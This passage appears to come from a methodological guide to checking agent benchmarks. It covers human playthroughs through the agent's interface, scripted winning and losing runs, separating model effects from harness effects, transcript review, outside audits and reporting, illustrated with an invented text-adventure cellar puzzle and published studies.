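| Few finish | Any result | Any result | Something is wrong with the trial, such as the pay or the choice of players |

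The second row seems the most likely, given how people fared with unfamiliar formats in the studies of games and next-token prediction. That result would support the critics' claim about people. It would also make the launch scores look less damning, because models without code tools were in the same position as the group that mostly failed.

Even so, no result in the table would show whether getting the game as numbers handicaps a model. Language models have read a lot of JSON and may handle it better than pictures. To find out, a tester has to give the same model the same games in both formats.

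### What a human playthrough can show under each meaning

If fairness means having the same information, a playthrough can give strong evidence. A person who wins using the agent's literal messages shows that they contain enough information to win, provided the person didn't rely on outside knowledge to fill a gap. If the person sees coloured squares instead, a win shows this only if a program can convert the agent's messages into exactly those squares. The tester can check the conversion without a player, but should check the whole history as well as single frames. A failure is much weaker evidence that information is missing, since the person may have been unable to read the format.

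If "fair" means that the person and the model get the same format, the tester can arrange this by taking the model's place at the model call. The playthrough then shows whether a person can use that format, but not whether it is equally hard for both players. ARC-AGI-3's human sessions don't use the same format as the agent's, so they can't be used to answer the critics.

If "fair" means **a format suited to each player**, a human playthrough tests only whether the format suits people. The 145 completed plays show that coloured squares suit them reasonably well. Finding out whether text, pictures or text with Python suits a particular model requires testing that model, and the answer may change with the next release.

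If it means **the format in use**, the person has to receive what the deployed agent will receive. Suppose a bookkeeping agent will work from database exports. A clerk who completes the task from those exports shows that they are sufficient, while a clerk who completes it in the usual accounting program shows only that the task is possible. This standard also covers the harness settings, but a human run doesn't help with those. For a company whose software preserves GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between turns, the relevant figure is 99.9%. If the software keeps only the model's notes, it is 62.7%.

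## Other checks, and how to report the result

A human playthrough can't show whether the scorer passes runs that should fail, because a person who really solves the task will pass whether the scorer is sound or too lenient. It also can't show how a different model would do, or how the same model would do in a different harness. Other checks can show these things, and several take less effort than having someone type commands for an afternoon. The effort estimates below are rough and assume a task as small as the house game.

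| Check | What it isolates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted solution | Environment, tools and scorer, plus the parser if the script sends raw replies | An hour or two to write, seconds to run |
| Agent that does nothing or acts at random | A scorer that is too generous | Under an hour |
| Model with the solution in its prompt | Finding the solution, as opposed to carrying it out | A few model runs |
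| Same model, different harness | The harness's contribution | A second harness and a full set of runs |
| Different model, same harness | The model's contribution | A full set of runs |
| Reading transcripts | Faults and shortcuts that don't show in the score | Minutes per run, or a model's fees |
| Outside audit | Mistakes that the team's own assumptions hide | Days or weeks, and usually a fee |

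### Scripts that should win and scripts that should lose

A team that has replayed a person's winning commands already has a scripted solution. The script is worth keeping because the team can rerun it after every change to the harness. For example, if a repair to the parser breaks the number lock, the script will fail the next time the team runs it.

The team also needs scripts that ought to lose. The simplest sends a harmless command such as "wait" until the steps run out. Another picks valid commands at random, which can expose faults that doing nothing would miss. Suppose the scorer records a win whenever the last message of the run contains the word "cellar". It correctly gives a win to a person who reaches the cellar and a zero to a script that waits in the kitchen. But it also gives a win to a random script that runs out of steps in the hall, where the message mentions a locked cellar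 door.

Random commands will seldom find a weakness that takes some cunning to exploit. Awesome Agents Weekly's *Benchmarks broken, AI finds zero-days at scale* mentions that UC Berkeley researchers got near-perfect scores on eight major agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Someone on the team should therefore spend an hour trying to score well without doing the task.

A related check is to withhold the observations from the model. The same newsletter mentions a Stanford study in which frontier models scored 70–80% on vision tests without seeing the images. If a model does equally well with and without the images, its score isn't evidence that the images are clear.

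Random play also gives a low score some scale. In its July report on EBR-bench, Epoch AI compared the models' fatigue, which shortens the in-game day, with that of an expert and of random play:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Playable rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |

The models were about halfway from random to expert play when measured by fatigue, but only a quarter of the way when measured by rounds, which limit how much a player can achieve.

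### Giving the model the solution

If the agent keeps failing at the cellar door, the tester can add "The code for the cellar door is 4172" to its prompt and repeat the runs. If the model now gets in, it can carry out the solution and lacked only the code. The harness may have hidden the code, or the model may not have looked for it.

If the model still fails, the problem is in carrying out the solution. If the scripted solution succeeds with the same commands, the parser, tools and game work for those commands. The remaining possibilities are that the model doesn't follow the advice or that a fault, such as a reply limit, affects only models.

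Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on EBR-bench by giving GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The models achieved 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives than in the ordinary ten-playthrough setting, but still scored well below the expert's 20. Epoch AI called the effect modest, given that the guide "essentially hands models the answer key."

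If the guide was an answer key, the models' main trouble was carrying out a known strategy. Epoch AI's description of their play supports this. The models often chased objectives recklessly and took on fatigue an expert would have avoided.

But the guide was less complete than an answer key. In late July Epoch AI replaced it with one that recommends a specific deck and lists steps to follow, and scores improved more than they had with the first guide. The choice of deck alone can matter a lot, because the strongest deck's maximum score may be twice the weakest's. Epoch AI doesn't say how large the new improvement was, and since September it has analysed these experiments internally instead of publishing charts.

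So the 2 to 3.5 objectives partly measured how good the first guide was. Before concluding that a model can't carry out a solution, the tester should check that the solution is specific enough to follow, for example by having a newcomer play from it.

### Changing the model and the harness separately

In this invented table, a team has run two models in two harnesses on the house game, 20 times for each combination.

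| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 90% |

Model B beats model A by 20 points in the old harness and by 40 in the new one, so the average model effect is 30 points. The new harness adds 30 points for model A and 50 for model B, an average harness effect of 40.

If the two effects simply added up, model B would score 70% in the new harness, which is the starting 20% plus 20 points for the better model and 30 for the better harness. It actually scores 90%, so the combination adds another 20 points. Perhaps model B writes long plans that the old harness cut off.

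A team that had run only model A in the old harness and model B in the new one would have seen a rise from 20% to 90% and might have credited all 70 points to the model.

If both models in the table score 20% in the old harness and 50% in the new one, the whole difference comes from the harness. If model A scores 20% in both harnesses and model B scores 40% in both, the difference comes from the model. If the models swap places between harnesses, which one is better depends on the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

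The extra effect of a combination is harder to measure than the average effects of the model and the harness. With 20 runs per combination, the average effects in the invented table have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 10 points, while the extra effect of 20 points has a standard error of about 19. The team can be fairly confident that the model and the harness both matter, but the extra 20 points could easily be chance. Measuring the extra effect as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many runs.

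#### Gains from changing only the interface

Xu and colleagues' list of failure types helped to predict what a person would notice. They also used the list to design an improved harness, Life-Harness. GPT-5.5 read a small model's training runs and proposed changes, and their system kept a change only if accuracy rose. They then froze the harness and tested it on new tasks, without altering the models or the environments.

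Their results for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, make a real two-by-two table:

| | Original harness | Life-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.5% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.2% | 98.1% |

Life-Harness raised the small model's score by 71.6 points and Opus 4.8's by 0.9, though Opus 4.8 had almost no room to improve. Opus 4.8 completed nearly every task through the original harness, so no fault in that harness can have made most of the tasks impossible. The small model's 16.5% score was mainly due to its own weakness, which Life-Harness compensated for.

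Most of that compensation came from one part of the harness, which detects repetition or stalled progress and prompts the agent to recover. Without this part, the small model's accuracy fell by 86.5%, to about 12%. Life-Harness also adds hints from earlier runs to the prompt. A higher score in a new harness therefore doesn't prove that the old one was faulty, because the new harness may have pulled the model out of loops or given it hints rather than repaired a broken command.

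The gains were smaller elsewhere, but strong models benefited too. Across seven environments, the small model's average rose from about 31% to 64%. On average, GPT-5.5 gained 2.8 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 3.4, and Opus 4.8 gained 4.4.

On a retail customer-service test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tied at 72.5% in the original harness. With Life-Harness, Opus 4.8 rose to 84.2% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 72.5%. Whether Opus 4.8 looks better than GPT-5.5 on this test therefore depends on the harness.

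### A text adventure that a later model finished

Sometimes a team can wait for a better model. In April 2026, the blogger derekjames built a text game with ten rooms, in which the player collects three keys to open the last door. The hardest puzzle is a crank that turns a chamber two rooms away, so the player has to turn the crank and then walk around to see what has changed.

In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, derekjames reported that agents using models up to Claude Opus 4.8 had all failed by June. The harness gave them a map and a detailed memory, and made them write down and revise hypotheses. Because the models often confused a diagram on the wall with the mechanism itself, derekjames blames their reasoning. The post also assumes that people make such connections fairly easily, but none of derekjames's posts from June to August reports a human playthrough of the game.

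derekjames, in *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, then described a single trial of Claude Fable 5, after changes to the harness to suit that model. Further trials would have cost too much for a hobby. Fable 5 correctly linked the crank to a newly opened passage. In August, Claude Opus 5 finished the whole game in 76 turns, 28 more than the best possible 48.

That win shows that a player can finish the game through the August interface. It doesn't show the same for earlier versions, because derekjames had adjusted the harness the night before. In the two-by-two table, older models failed in the older harness and a newer model succeeded in the newer one, but the other two combinations are missing. Running Opus 5 in the harness from the day before, and Opus 4.8 in the adjusted one, would show how much the adjustments helped.

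In the older versions, the interface allowed players past the rotating chamber, since earlier agents sometimes got through by luck and Fable 5 worked out how the chamber turned in two of three trials. There is less evidence that players could get past the later puzzles, such as one with a magnifying glass, on which even Opus 5 wasted seven turns.

A person could have tested all ten rooms in April. The shortest solution is 48 commands, so even a slow player would probably have finished within an afternoon. Waiting for Opus 5 took four months, and if it had failed too, derekjames still wouldn't have known whether the game was winnable through the agent's interface.

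### Transcripts and outside audits

A transcript is the full record of a run, with every prompt, reply and result. A few are easy to read by hand, but a large evaluation produces too many for that. Kapoor and colleagues had language models search their transcripts, then checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. This check shows how many of the flags are correct, but not how many faults the search missed.

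In 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Comparing this rate with the rate in successful runs gives a better idea of how much the obstacles matter, as with the lost code in the house game.

The search also found that one harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, made scores too high because it put worked examples in the prompt, and some of them were actual test tasks. A human player would have seen the examples too, but might not have known that some were test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the problem only after paying for the runs, and had to leave that harness out of their analysis.

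A person typing raw replies would have had a better chance of noticing a fault in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it "false". Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the scorer treated the explanation as their answer.

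An outside audit can find problems the team has stopped noticing, such as the bug in EBR-bench's game engine. But auditors need enough information to reach a verdict. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had graded one benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and that four others had too little information to grade. A team that wants an audit should keep its code, task data and complete logs from the start.

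### An order of work for one day

A small team with one disputed task should first run the checks that could make the human session unnecessary. If the scripted solution fails, for instance, the team learns that the task is broken without anyone spending three hours typing commands.

1. In the first hour, read five failed transcripts, including the reason each reply ended.
2. In the second hour, run an agent that does nothing, an agent that acts at random, and a scripted solution that goes through the parser.
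3. For the next three hours, have an outsider play the task by typing raw replies.
4. In the last two hours, trace the player's surprises in the log and repair the clearest fault.
5. Overnight, rerun the model as many times as before, and add a few runs with the solution in its prompt.

This leaves out the second harness and the audit. If the rerun still scores zero and nobody has found a fault, the second harness is the better next step because the team can start on it the next morning.

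### An order of work for a large evaluation

If a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, the team should write a winning and a losing script for each one before it pays for any model runs. It should then run a pilot on a small sample of tasks, with two models in two harnesses. Reading the transcripts from such a pilot might have exposed the TAU-bench examples before the full runs.

People can then play a random sample of the tasks, plus every task on which all the pilot runs scored zero. The full run comes after the repairs.

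Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, an average of a little under $2 each, but the price per run varies widely. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. At such prices, a few days of human playthroughs are a small part of the budget.

The auditor should get access before publication, while the team can still act on the findings. After any later repair, the team should rerun every model on the affected tasks, because a fix can change the scores of models that seemed to be doing fine.

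### What to put in the report

Published human results often lack the details a reader needs. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that read images. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one gave the participants' time limit and only one gave their screen resolution.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in AI companies' model reports, asks reports with a human baseline to give the number of participants, their qualifications and how evaluators recruited them. Reports should also give the participants' results, the test conditions, the resources participants could use, and any differences from the AI's test. A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical. The checklist by Wei and colleagues serves the same purpose for full baseline studies.

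A control needs a few more items, because its readers want to know about the software as well as the people. Suppose the team in the invented cellar example also repairs the lock, so that it accepts "enter code 4172". A new player then opens the door at step 74, and the model opens it in 11 of 20 new runs. The report could contain this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry point | Model call, with typed raw replies |
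| Version | Saved copies of the harness before and after each repair; the model's exact name, provider and dates |
| Departures from parity | Larger type; 20 minutes of practice in another house; players remembered steps the harness had deleted |
| Players | Three friends of the tester who had played a few text games and never seen this house |
| Attempts | Two full playthroughs, and one takeover from step 90 of run 14 |
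| Outcomes | First player gave up at step 126; second got stuck until the tester supplied the missing sentence; third opened the door after both repairs |
| Faults found | Harness cut observations at 500 characters; lock rejected "enter code 4172" |
| Reruns after repair | Model opened the door in 0 of 20 runs originally, 7 of 20 after the first repair and 11 of 20 after the second |

The dates and provider matter because, as Kapoor and colleagues found, some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name without notice. The table should include the two unsuccessful players as well as the successful one. With only 20 runs each time, the rise from 7 to 11 could easily be due to chance, so the report shouldn't present it as the effect of the second repair.

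In this example, the agent never read the notice in five of the nine remaining failures, and in the other four a summary left out the code. A press release might put the result like this:

> Human testing confirmed that the interface is fair, so the model's remaining failures show the limits of its ability.

That is too strong. It doesn't define "fair" or mention that only one person succeeded, and it blames the model for four failures that may be due to the memory design. The evidence supports this instead:

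> After two repairs, one newcomer opened the cellar door using the agent's messages and command format, so at least one route to success works through the interface. The model opened the door in 11 of 20 runs (55%). Four of its nine failures came after a summary left out the code, so 55% may understate what the model could do with a better memory system. The human run did not test for this problem, because the player could remember the code.
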